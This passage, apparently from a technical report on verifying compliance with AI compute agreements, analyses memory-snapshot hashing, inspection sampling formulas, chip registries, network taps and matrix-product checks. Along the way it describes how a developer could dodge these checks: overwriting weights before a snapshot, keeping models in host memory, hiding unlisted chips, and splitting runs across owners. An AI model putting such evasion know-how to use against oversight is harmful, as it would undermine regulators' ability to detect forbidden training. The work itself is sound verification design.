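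Waiting for running kernels to finish also weakens an audit. A Prover could write a kernel that detects when new work stops arriving and overwrites the weights before it finishes. Overwriting 84 GB takes about 10 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth, though the Prover would have to restore the lost work from a backup. The recorder could prevent this by stopping kernels partway through, but it might then take the snapshot during an optimizer update, with some weights from one training step and the rest from the next. The snapshot would still be accurate, because the memory did hold that mixture, but it would be harder to check. A Merkle tree helps because the Verifier can compare each block separately with the two steps.

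### Hashing 192 GB in parallel

A standard hash function processes its input in order. SHA-256 takes 64 bytes at a time and mixes them with the result so far, so thousands of processors can't share the work of computing one hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, hashing 192 GB would take almost ten minutes.

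Their own system checks that nobody has tampered with a model or dataset between its publisher and the GPU that uses it. It divides the hashing with a Merkle tree. One kernel cuts the data into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate GPU thread to hash. A second kernel then combines the hashes in pairs until only the root is left. 192 GB would require 23 million blocks and 25 rounds of pairing.

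On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, the best version of the tree was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Gan and Ghodsi also ran the code on three other NVIDIA GPUs and got identical hashes, which matters because the Verifier may have to recompute a hash on different hardware.

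PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, puts each layer wherever there is room, so a model's layers are scattered across memory. Gathering them into one continuous stretch before hashing requires as much free memory as the model itself occupies, which a nearly full accelerator doesn't have. Hashing the layers in place took only 54 MB of working space for GPT2-XL. Scaled in proportion, a 192 GB snapshot would need about 1.2 GB, though larger blocks would reduce this. The recorder would have to reserve that space permanently and stop the Prover from storing anything there. Otherwise, it would overwrite some of the data it was about to hash.

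Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use a simpler scheme. Their system, AFTUNE, lets customers of a cloud company check that it trained a model as agreed. It splits each array of numbers into *m* chunks, and the GPU hashes all the chunks in parallel. The host then joins the results end to end and hashes them once:

H(X) = H( h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁ )

This is called map-reduce hashing, after a common way of splitting up large computations. It works well for the arrays that AFTUNE handles but would be clumsy for the whole memory. To check one chunk, the Verifier needs the hashes of all the others. For 192 GB of memory in 8,192-byte chunks, those hashes would total 750 MB, and the host would have to hash them in order. A tree needs only 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, for the same check.

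AFTUNE's measurements are useful because they come from live training. On NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with 96 GB of memory, Jin and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples. This took 115 seconds without AFTUNE and 128 to 147 seconds with it, an overhead of 11 to 28 percent. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the overhead was 18 to 36 percent. Hashing usually accounted for most of the overhead, since training has to wait while the GPU computes the hashes. These runs used a simple optimizer. Switching to AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, raised Llama's overhead from 21 to 33 percent in the same configuration.

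Occasional snapshots should add far less overhead than that. AFTUNE hashes activations and gradients at every training step, and weights and optimizer state every 4 to 16 steps, in a run whose steps take about a second each. A recorder on Shavit's schedule would hash much more data at once, but only about every ten days. The two schemes also differ in what they can detect. In AFTUNE, the cloud company computes the hashes itself, and the customer later has randomly chosen parts of the training repeated in a TEE. These checks can expose a false account of a declared job, but the company could run a second job without hashing any of it.

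Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar tree for Intel GPUs, with code for SHA-256 and the longer SHA-384. They say it cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and that the hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. These are summary figures, less informative than AFTUNE's measurements of particular training runs. Their system also can't yet prove that the GPU ran the hashing code as written. Such proof depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a processor's TEE to its accelerators.

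A B200-class chip cannot hash its own memory as fast as it can read it. Reading 192 GB at 8 TB/s takes 24 milliseconds, but keeping up with that rate using SHA-256 would take well over a hundred trillion simple instructions a second. That is more than the chip's general-purpose units can manage, and the matrix units that provide most of its speed are of little use for hashing. Spoczynski and Melara argue that memory bandwidth sets the limit, because SHA-256 needs only about 64 operations for each 64-byte block, but each of those operations is a round of some twenty or more simple instructions.

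A fifth of a second seems more realistic. The largest speed-up that Gan and Ghodsi measured with a Merkle tree was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. If the 26 seconds on the ordinary processor were also for SHA-3, that speed-up means the A6000 needed about a tenth of a second. It would then have been hashing at roughly 12 percent of the speed at which it can read its memory. At the same proportion, the example chip would hash 192 GB in 0.2 seconds. The Intel figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte implies just under 0.2 seconds. Neither figure was measured on a chip of this size.

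### What snapshots would cost the example cluster

The figures below are worst-case calculations from the specifications of the 100,000-chip cluster and do not appear in any of the papers. They assume 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the rate in Shavit's worked examples, so the cluster would take 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds.

In a large training job, every step needs results from all the chips, so when one chip freezes the others soon have to wait for it. The worst case is a cluster that runs only one such job, because every freeze then delays the whole cluster.

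| What the chip does while frozen | Length of each freeze | Total delay per day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads its memory at full speed, the lower limit for hashing | 24 milliseconds | 4 minutes | 0.3% |
| Hashes its memory at the estimated speed | 0.2 seconds | 33 minutes | 2.3% |
| Copies its memory to the host | 3 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes | 35% |

Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers might tolerate an overhead of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong support from senior leaders. Hashing alone would be acceptable under a regulation, but copying the memory during the freeze would add too much overhead even with strong support.

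Nearly all of the loss comes from chips waiting for each other. A single chip spends an average of only 0.3 seconds a day copying its memory. A job on 1,000 chips would lose five minutes a day, or 0.35 percent. A chip that answers users' requests on its own would delay only those users. The 35 percent estimate for the largest job is somewhat too high because some freezes would overlap. On average, 0.35 chips would be frozen at any moment. If the freezes were timed independently and at random, at least one chip would be frozen 1 − e^(−0.35), or about 29 percent, of the time.

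Storage is a smaller problem. Ten thousand copies of 192 GB a day come to 1.9 PB, an average of 22 GB/s, which is less than half the capacity of one chip's network link. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28 TB hard drive at about €500. A day's copies would fill 69 drives costing about €34,000, and keeping them for 30 days would take roughly €1 million of drives, before backups. They calculate that even €22.5 million of drives would be less than 1 percent of the total cost of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs.

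The Prover would also have to protect these copies. A full snapshot of a chip that serves users includes its key-value cache, which holds traces of private conversations. Those traces would otherwise disappear within minutes, but the Prover would have to keep them until the Verifier could no longer ask for the snapshot.

### Shorter freezes and fewer copies

Most of the 35 percent is avoidable if the chip can go back to work while the copying continues. Ordinary processors have hardware that helps with this by tracking which parts of memory a program changes, but GPUs lack it. Huang and colleagues imitate it in software. Their system stops the job for less than a millisecond, marks the memory as needing a copy, and lets the job continue. Before each kernel starts, the system works out which parts of memory the kernel will write to and copies any that haven't been copied yet.

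On an A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, the system moved a running language model with 13 billion weights from one machine to another. The interruption fell from 7.9 seconds to 0.4. If the example cluster froze for only a millisecond per snapshot, it would lose ten seconds a day.

I wouldn't rely on this method for the hash itself. The system infers what a kernel will write mainly from the instructions that launch it, with extra checks for less familiar kernels. It was right for every application tested, but none of those was designed to fool it. It would be safer for trusted firmware to hash the memory during the freeze, and for the Prover's own software to copy the frozen contents in the background afterwards. The Prover would have every reason to copy correctly, because a faulty copy wouldn't match the hash. Only the hashing would interrupt the job, for about 2.3 percent of the day. The Prover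 would also need some spare memory to hold old data that the job overwrites before the copying is finished.

Deduplication (storing identical blocks only once) reduces the volume of the copies. It works best for inference. If every chip in the cluster served the same 140 GB model, each snapshot would add only the other 52 GB, and the daily total would fall from 1.9 PB to about 0.5 PB. In training, the weights and optimizer state change at every step, so snapshots from different moments have little in common. Deduplication doesn't speed up hashing, because the GPU doesn't track which blocks have changed and the recorder has to read them all again each time.

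For training, the Prover could save fewer copies and recompute the rest. AFTUNE can store the weights and optimizer state only at intervals, and recompute the states in between by repeating the training from the last stored point. A single different bit would change the hash, so the repeated run has to match the original exactly. Jin and colleagues found that some layers have no exactly repeatable version on some accelerators, and they store those layers more often. Reproducing the whole memory would be harder, because it also contains the remains of old activations and other data the program left behind.

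Freezing all the chips at the same time would almost eliminate the waiting. One three-second freeze every ten days would give the same number of snapshots per chip, copies included, and take a negligible amount of time. Hashing the whole cluster every hour would take only about five seconds a day, but saving everything every hour would not be practical because each full copy of the cluster's memory is 19.2 PB. Simultaneous hashes would also be more useful to the Verifier because they would cover all the shards of a model at the same point in training, whereas the Verifier can't even tell from a single shard how many others there are.

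The difficulty is telling all the chips to freeze without warning the Prover. Shavit considers a central server that the Verifier trusts, but its signal would have to travel through the Prover's network, and the Prover could delay it while swapping the weights. Shavit doesn't offer a solution. The chips could instead work out for themselves when to freeze, using a shared secret number and synchronised clocks. But anyone who extracted that number from one chip would know the schedule for all of them.

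Simultaneous snapshots also leave long gaps. Suppose the Prover uses the whole cluster for an undeclared job that lasts one day. Independent timing would produce about 10,000 hashes during the job. With one simultaneous snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 90 percent chance that it would produce none. Freezing the chips in groups would be a reasonable compromise. With 100 groups of 1,000 chips, each on its own random schedule, there would be about ten freezes a day. Together, these would delay the largest job by 30 seconds, even with copying, and at least one would almost certainly capture the day-long job.

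### What a matching hash proves

If the recorder is honest and the memory was frozen, a matching preimage proves that exactly those bytes were in that chip's HBM at that moment, so the Prover can't substitute a different model later. Shavit notes that even if every weight in a shard were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^(1,000,000) possible shards, so nobody will come across a harmless one that happens to match.

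The proof covers only what was in HBM, not the small memories on the chip or anything on the host. A Prover could keep a forbidden model in host memory and load it onto the accelerator for an hour each day. Each random snapshot would then have about a 1 in 24 chance of catching it.

The Verifier also can't tell from the hash what the bytes mean. A stretch of memory might hold weights, optimizer state, leftovers from an earlier job, or part of a climate simulation, since scientists also use these chips. The Prover has to provide a map of the memory, and the Verifier needs a way to check it.

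A snapshot also doesn't show where the weights came from. The hash would be the same whether they were the result of a month's training on this cluster or the Prover had copied them from a disk a minute earlier. Shavit therefore calls a lone weight shard useless to the Verifier. It becomes evidence when the Prover has to supply a training transcript, the record of the data order, settings, random seed and checkpoints needed to reproduce the run. Those details determine the weights almost completely, so a false transcript is unlikely to produce the bytes that the chip recorded.

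## How many snapshots and chip inspections are enough

A hash recorded during a forbidden training run can expose the run only if the Verifier collects it. Examining all 100,000 chips in the example cluster every month would take a very large number of inspectors. Shavit instead has the Verifier inspect a random sample large enough that it will probably include at least one chip from any big run.

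### What happens at an inspection

Chips could send their hashes remotely, and Shavit thinks this may be enough to deter most Provers. But a determined Prover can eventually defeat the protections on a chip's keys and firmware, so the Verifier also examines some chips in person.

The Verifier asks for a chip by its serial number. An inspector visits the data centre, or, if the Prover doesn't want a rival's inspectors in the building, it ships the server, without its storage drives, to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number, which also shows that the Prover hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then copies the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the recorder.

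The Prover must then supply a training transcript for every hash on the chip, even those from small jobs.

### The sampling formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Training compute that counts as a large run, in operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at 10¹⁵ a second) |
| C | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
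| T_m | Monitoring period: how soon after the run ends the Verifier wants to detect it, in days | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Probability of detection that the Verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |

A chip running at full speed performs aT operations during the run, so the run needs at least H/(aT) chips, or 3,819 in the example. Full speed is the worst case for the Verifier because a run on slower chips would need more of them, making them easier to find. In that case, the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part is H/(aTC), or 3.8 percent.

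The chip must also have recorded a snapshot. Each chip averages fT_m = 3 snapshots per monitoring period, at random times, and the probability that it has none is e^(−fT_m), or about 5 percent. The probability that one inspection yields evidence is therefore

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT_m)) = 0.0382 × 0.950 = 0.0363.

An inspection finds nothing with probability 1 − q. The run lasts T/T_m monitoring periods, with s inspections in each, so the probability that they all find nothing is (1 − q) raised to the power sT/T_m. The Verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives Shavit's Equation 1:

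s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × T_m/T

In the example, T and T_m are equal, so s = log 0.1 / log 0.9637. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, that is about 62 inspections a month, or 758 a year.

Shavit's own table gives 771. The difference seems to come from replacing log(1 − q) with −q, which is accurate when q is small. The table below compares the two results for runs of different sizes. The last two rows are projections for larger models.

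| Model | Training compute H | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips, exact formula | Shavit's figure, 100,000 chips | Shavit's figure, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 121 | 24,300 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 222 | 13,300 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 988 | 2,970 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,819 | 758 | 771 | 77,200 |
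| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 48,997 | 45 | 60 | 6,020 |

The approximation errs on the side of too many inspections, and only noticeably when a run takes up much of the cluster. It also leads to a useful rule of thumb:

s ≈ 2.42 × aCT_m / H

Here aCT_m is all the computing the chips could do in a monitoring period, so aCT_m/H is the number of threshold-sized runs that would fit into it. At these settings the Verifier needs about 2.4 inspections per run. The 100,000 H100s could do 26 such runs a month, which gives 63 inspections. The speed and number of chips matter only through their product, so half as many chips at twice the speed would need the same number of inspections.

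The stated probability of catching a run applies only to runs of at least 2H, because the evidence comes from snapshots taken after the run passes H. Earlier snapshots don't prove a violation, since the Prover could still have stopped in time, and a run that ends soon after passing H leaves hardly any later ones. Shavit argues that smaller violations may matter little, since models improve slowly with extra compute. A Verifier that disagrees can set H to half the legal limit, which roughly doubles the inspections.

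Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the Prover. With a tenth as many chips for ten times as long, each inspection is a tenth as likely to find a chip used in the run, but the Verifier carries out ten times as many inspections before the run ends. In the example, the probability of detection falls only from 90 to 89.6 percent, and the Prover has to wait ten months. Shavit found a reduction of less than 5 percent even for runs stretched a hundredfold. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. With three times as many chips for ten days, the total number of snapshots stays the same, but more chips hold at least one snapshot. The same 62 inspections would then detect the run 99 percent of the time.

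Checking the hashes may take more work than collecting them. The 62 chips would hold about 187 hashes, and the Verifier would have to check a transcript for each. If the chips send their hashes to a trusted server, the Verifier can sample from the full list. About 3.8 percent of those hashes would come from the large run, so 59 random checks would give the same 90 percent probability of including at least one of them. Inspectors would still have to examine chips for tampering.

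In 2023, Shavit also applied the formula to a possible world several years later, with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody had carried out such inspections.

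### When all the chips freeze together

If all the chips freeze at the same moments, a run that falls between two freezes leaves no evidence on any of them, and inspecting all 100,000 would find nothing. For a run lasting one monitoring period, the probability of detection becomes

(1 − e^(−fT_m)) × [1 − (1 − H/(aTC))^s],

which can never exceed 1 − e^(−fT_m). This limit is not in Shavit's paper but follows from the same model. In the example it is about 95 percent, however many chips the Verifier inspects. Doubling the snapshot rate to one every five days raises it to about 99.8 percent. The table shows the inspections needed each month.

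| Probability of detection | Independent snapshots, f = 0.1 | Shared times, f = 0.1 | Shared times, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | 76 | 60 |
| 95% | 81 | 216 | 78 |
| 99% | 125 | Impossible | 126 |

Doubling the snapshot rate would make the Prover store twice as many copies. Freezing the chips in 100 separately timed groups of 1,000 avoids the limit without extra snapshots. A run on 3,819 chips would use chips from at least four groups, and the probability that none of the four froze in 30 days is e^(−12), or about six in a million.

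### The list of chips

The Verifier can sample only the chips it knows about. If the Prover runs a forbidden job entirely on unlisted chips, no number of inspections of the listed ones will find it. The hidden stock needn't be large. About 350 B200s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, and they would fit into 44 eight-GPU servers.

Shavit proposes a directory of every data-centre AI chip and its owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so an international consortium could count the chips as they were made. It would then track each chip through cutting, packaging and sale, and the last holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Owners would report resales and damage, and the random inspections would also check that the directory was still accurate.

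No such directory exists. The best public figures are estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. It covers chips designed by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI says provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power. These estimates are good enough for studying the industry, but an error of one percent in the total would be 150,000 H100s, nearly forty times what the example run needs.

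A directory started now would also begin with a large gap, because companies have already sold millions of chips without a trustworthy recorder. Shavit accepts that these chips limit how small a run the system can detect. Some newer chips, such as those used for climate modelling, may also have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably tell that work from AI training. In the formula, exempt chips count the same as unlisted ones, because either could be used to hide training. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace chips that are too insecure to monitor.

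### Tampered and missing chips

Equation 1 also assumes that inspectors recognise every recorder that has been tampered with. If the Prover disabled the recorders on all 3,819 chips, the chips would hold no snapshots from the run, and the damage would be the only evidence. Inspectors would need to examine 59 chips a month if they noticed the damage every time, or 119 if they noticed it only half the time. More inspections would not help against a factory flaw that leaves no damage.

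The Prover could also claim that a chip no longer exists. Of the 62 chips selected in a month, only two or three would have taken part in the run, and the Prover might report only those as broken and scrapped. Shavit proposes investigating if a large number of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed, but two or three losses in a cluster of 100,000 would look ordinary. An agreement could address this by requiring the Prover to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them, or by counting a missing chip as a failed inspection.

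### Runs spread over several owners

A run split between owners is hard to find if the Verifier audits only one of them. Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 H100s and contribute 382 of them to a joint run. The usual 62 inspections a month at one company would detect the run about 20 percent of the time. Making 62 inspections at each of the ten would restore the probability to about 90 percent, because the inspections would then sample from all the chips in the run. Shavit therefore suggests that an international Verifier treat all Provers as one, which matters most where a government could force several companies to take part in a run.

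This works only if nearly all owners are covered. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other owners held the equivalent of over four million H100s. An agreement between the United States and China would leave a similar gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China and nearly a fifth elsewhere.

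Under today's self-reported thresholds, as Ansari notes, a developer could also escape notice by spreading training across separately reporting parties.

### Today's chips and cheaper training

For the example cluster of 100,000 B200s and the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives about 140 inspections a month, or 1,700 a year. Two inspectors could manage that at Shavit's pace. To catch runs that reach the threshold itself, not just those twice its size, the Verifier would need about 280 a month. These figures assume chips running at their full listed speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and 55 inspections a month would be enough instead of 140.

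The world's computing power has roughly reached the level Shavit's scenario assumed, which was equal to 30 million H100s. Josh You (2026) put the total at around 20 million in May 2026 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at that rate since May, it is now about 33 million. Detecting runs of the same size worldwide would then take about 250,000 inspections a year and 250 inspectors. An inspectorate of that size is still feasible, but its workload will grow 2.5-fold every year if the threshold stays at 10²⁵.

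Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A rule meant to cover a particular level of ability would therefore have to lower H over time, which raises the number of inspections roughly in proportion to 1/H. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines scores from 38 tests into one scale of ability, uses three families of Llama models to measure how ability rises with compute, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods.

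The uncertainty is very large. Results for the three Llama families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate rose to ninefold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, based on the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of ability. That figure may be inflated by comparisons with a few older models that used far more compute than they needed.

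If the number of inspections needed grows sixfold a year, the example cluster would need about 850 a month after one year and 5,100 a month after two. That is over 60,000 a year, more than half the number of chips in the cluster. Worldwide, growth in computing power would multiply the number of inspections by another 2.5 each year, for a combined increase of about fifteenfold a year.

Shavit expected the burden to grow in this way but thought the most worrying runs would be the largest, which need few inspections. Recent evidence makes that less certain. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits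 rapid progress in algorithms.

The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods. The example cluster would need only 13 inspections a month to catch a run of that size, so sampling could work well for the newest and largest models. Many more inspections are needed when a rule must also cover abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

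A fixed threshold can also become too low. Ansari points out that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. That would cut the example cluster's inspections from 140 a month to 13, but it would exempt most of this year's Claude models. Replacing the compute threshold with tests of ability wouldn't remove the problem, because the Verifier would still have to estimate the smallest run that could produce the forbidden ability before choosing a sample size.

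Unlisted chips also become more dangerous as training requires less compute. At the central estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²³ in two years. The number of B200s needed to reach it within a year would fall from about 350 to about ten, little more than one server. A Verifier can hire more inspectors as H falls, but the directory of chips would have to be accurate to within about one server.

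## Attesting random samples of traffic and computation

Between snapshots, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data and carry out trillions of calculations a second. The Verifier can check this activity too, but there is too much to check in full, so it checks a small random sample. This works only if the Prover can't predict which part will be sampled.

### Sampling during the work or afterwards

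A device can save only random samples of the data as it passes, as Baker and colleagues propose for their network taps. Alternatively, it can hash all the data, and the Verifier can later demand the original data behind a few of the hashes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends hashing everything and gives the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

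Keeping only a sample is cheaper. In the comments on the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests this for the very fast links between data centres. Every optical fibre would have a splitter, and the Verifier would record from randomly chosen fibres at times the Prover can't predict. Suppose one recording device serves 1,000 fibres and switches to a random one every second. If the Prover uses one fibre for a hidden job lasting an hour, the device has a 97 percent chance of recording from that fibre at least once during the job. But a hidden transfer that takes one second will escape 99.9 percent of the time, leaving no record to examine later.

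Hashing everything leaves a record that the Verifier can return to. In Cankaya's design, the process has six steps.

1. A tap hashes each group of data packets and sends the hash to both sides. Each side notes the time of arrival.
2. The Prover hashes its own copy of the data, to confirm that the tap sent out a correct hash and nothing else.
3. The Prover keeps the original data, or the means to regenerate it, and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
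4. Days or months later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The Prover delivers the original data and the settings of those jobs to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the result with the rules.
6. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

The Prover must hand over its hashes before the Verifier chooses which jobs to check. Suppose the Prover ran 1,000 jobs, one of them forbidden. If it knew which jobs the Verifier would check, it could write honest records for those and invent the others. Once it has handed over all 1,000 hashes, the false record is fixed, and chance determines whether it is sampled. Similarly, if a tap records random pieces of traffic, the Prover must not learn that the tap was recording a piece until that piece has passed.

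The Verifier can choose the sample alone, since it wants the choice to be unpredictable. If the Prover objects that a rival would pick the most valuable secrets, the two can choose together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side secretly picks a number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number.

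If a share *q* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − q)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1 percent of records. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work for one server or for 100,000, although 0.1 percent of a large cluster's computing is a much larger amount.

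### How much data there is at each point

The amount of data falls steeply with distance from the processor. The first three data rates below are Petrie and Aarne's figures for an H100. The fourth is the rate of the network link in the running example, and the last is Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a cluster that spends all its time answering users. The daily totals assume every link runs at full speed.

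| Where | Data rate per chip | Data per chip per day | Computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between processor and HBM | 3 TB/s | 259 PB | 11% |
| Links to neighbouring GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 78 PB | 3% |
| Host link (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 11 PB | 0.5% |
| Cluster network | 50 GB/s | 4.3 PB | 0.2% |
| Data centre boundary | 0.0004 GB/s | 35 GB | Negligible |

AES-GCM, the usual encryption method, also authenticates the data, so a guarantee processor that receives a message can confirm that another guarantee processor sent it and that nobody changed it in transit. If the guarantee processors authenticate all traffic, the Verifier doesn't need to sample transfers.

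Petrie and Aarne's estimates of the computing power this would take, mentioned earlier, come from counting operations. The encryption runs through 14 rounds of about four operations for each byte, which they round to 50 in total. Authentication adds half as much again, for about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take

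900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%

of its computing power. The same sum gives 11 percent for HBM. For PCIe, the report prints the HBM data rate by mistake, which would give 11 percent again, but 128 GB/s gives the 0.5 percent that it states. At 50 GB/s, the cluster network would need about 0.2 percent.

A dedicated circuit can run AES-GCM so that the accelerator doesn't have to. Most of the calculation doesn't depend on the message, so the circuit can do that part in advance and then combine the result with the data almost without delay. Network cards already encrypt up to 100 GB/s this way, though no ordinary card has to handle as much traffic as HBM does.

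The traffic inside the cluster is too large to store in full. With all its network links at full speed, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would move 432,000 PB a day. At the hard-drive price that Cankaya and colleagues use, storing one day's data would take €7.7 billion of drives, while a random one part in 100,000 would fit on €77,000 of drives. Taps inside the data centre would therefore have to sample traffic as it passes, while taps at the boundary can hash all of it.

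Cankaya reaches the same conclusion from hardware prices in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, and taps inside it, with random sampling, about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The estimate for internal taps applies to optical fibre, where a splitter can divert some of the light without delaying the rest. It is still unclear whether the fastest links can lose that light without needing amplifiers.

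Copper is harder to tap because the tap has to read the electrical signal and send it out again. Operators use copper for distances of up to about five metres, which covers most connections within a rack. One way to tap it is to modify the switch chips, which requires their manufacturer's cooperation. Another is to put a signal repeater in the cable, which delays each hop by at least about 60 nanoseconds. Cankaya expects either method to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Until then, the Verifier would have to rely on boundary traffic and records from the chips to find a job that fits inside one rack.

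### Authenticating one block in a hundred

Petrie and Aarne also describe a less demanding scheme for guarantee processors that can't authenticate everything. When two of them open a connection, they privately share a key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data the sender will authenticate, on average about one in *N*. Every block carries what looks like an authentication code, but most are filler, and an attacker without the seed can't tell which are real.

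The receiver checks only a random portion of the real codes, which saves more work. The random selection also stops an attacker who controls one receiving device from using it to test which blocks are safe to alter. For the same reason, the receiver should react to a bad code after an irregular delay.

With *N* = 100, authenticating HBM traffic would take about 0.1 percent of an H100's computing power instead of 11 percent. If the receiver checks half of the real codes, an attacker who alters one block will escape detection 99.5 percent of the time, but one who alters 1,000 scattered blocks will escape it less than 1 percent of the time. The scheme therefore suits claims about bulk data, such as a claim that one chip received a gradient from another. It protects a single important number poorly, and Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the blocks that contain running totals of computation.

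They acknowledge other weaknesses. The data travels unencrypted, so an attacker on the cable can read it. The authentication circuit must also run constantly, because an attacker could otherwise learn from its power use or timing which blocks were real. The security of a larger system is also much harder to reason about when any given block may be false. Petrie and Aarne do not report that anyone has built the scheme.

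### Checking the arithmetic

Authenticated traffic shows which data moved between chips, but a chip could still have computed something other than what the Prover declared. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor recompute a random portion of each result. Petrie's chiplet under the memory could do the same.

Most of an accelerator's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second, so a small square of the product, called a tile, can be recomputed without the rest. If both matrices have 16,384 rows and columns, the product contains 16,384 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, and recomputing one takes 1/16,384 of the work. If the Prover has falsified 1 percent of the tiles, recomputing 320 randomly chosen tiles has a 96 percent chance of exposing this. If it has falsified only one tile,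 the chance drops to 2 percent.

Freivalds' test checks a whole matrix product at once, without the slow step of multiplying A by B. The Verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, x, called a probe. It multiplies B by x, then multiplies A by the result. The final answer should equal the claimed product C multiplied by x.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the Prover claims (43, 51) for the second row. There are four possible probes:

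| Probe x | A(Bx) | Cx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A random probe detects the false number half the time. For matrices of any size, one probe misses an error at most half the time, and eight independent probes all miss it at most once in 256. For the matrices with 16,384 rows, eight probes require about 1/680 as many multiplications as the full product.

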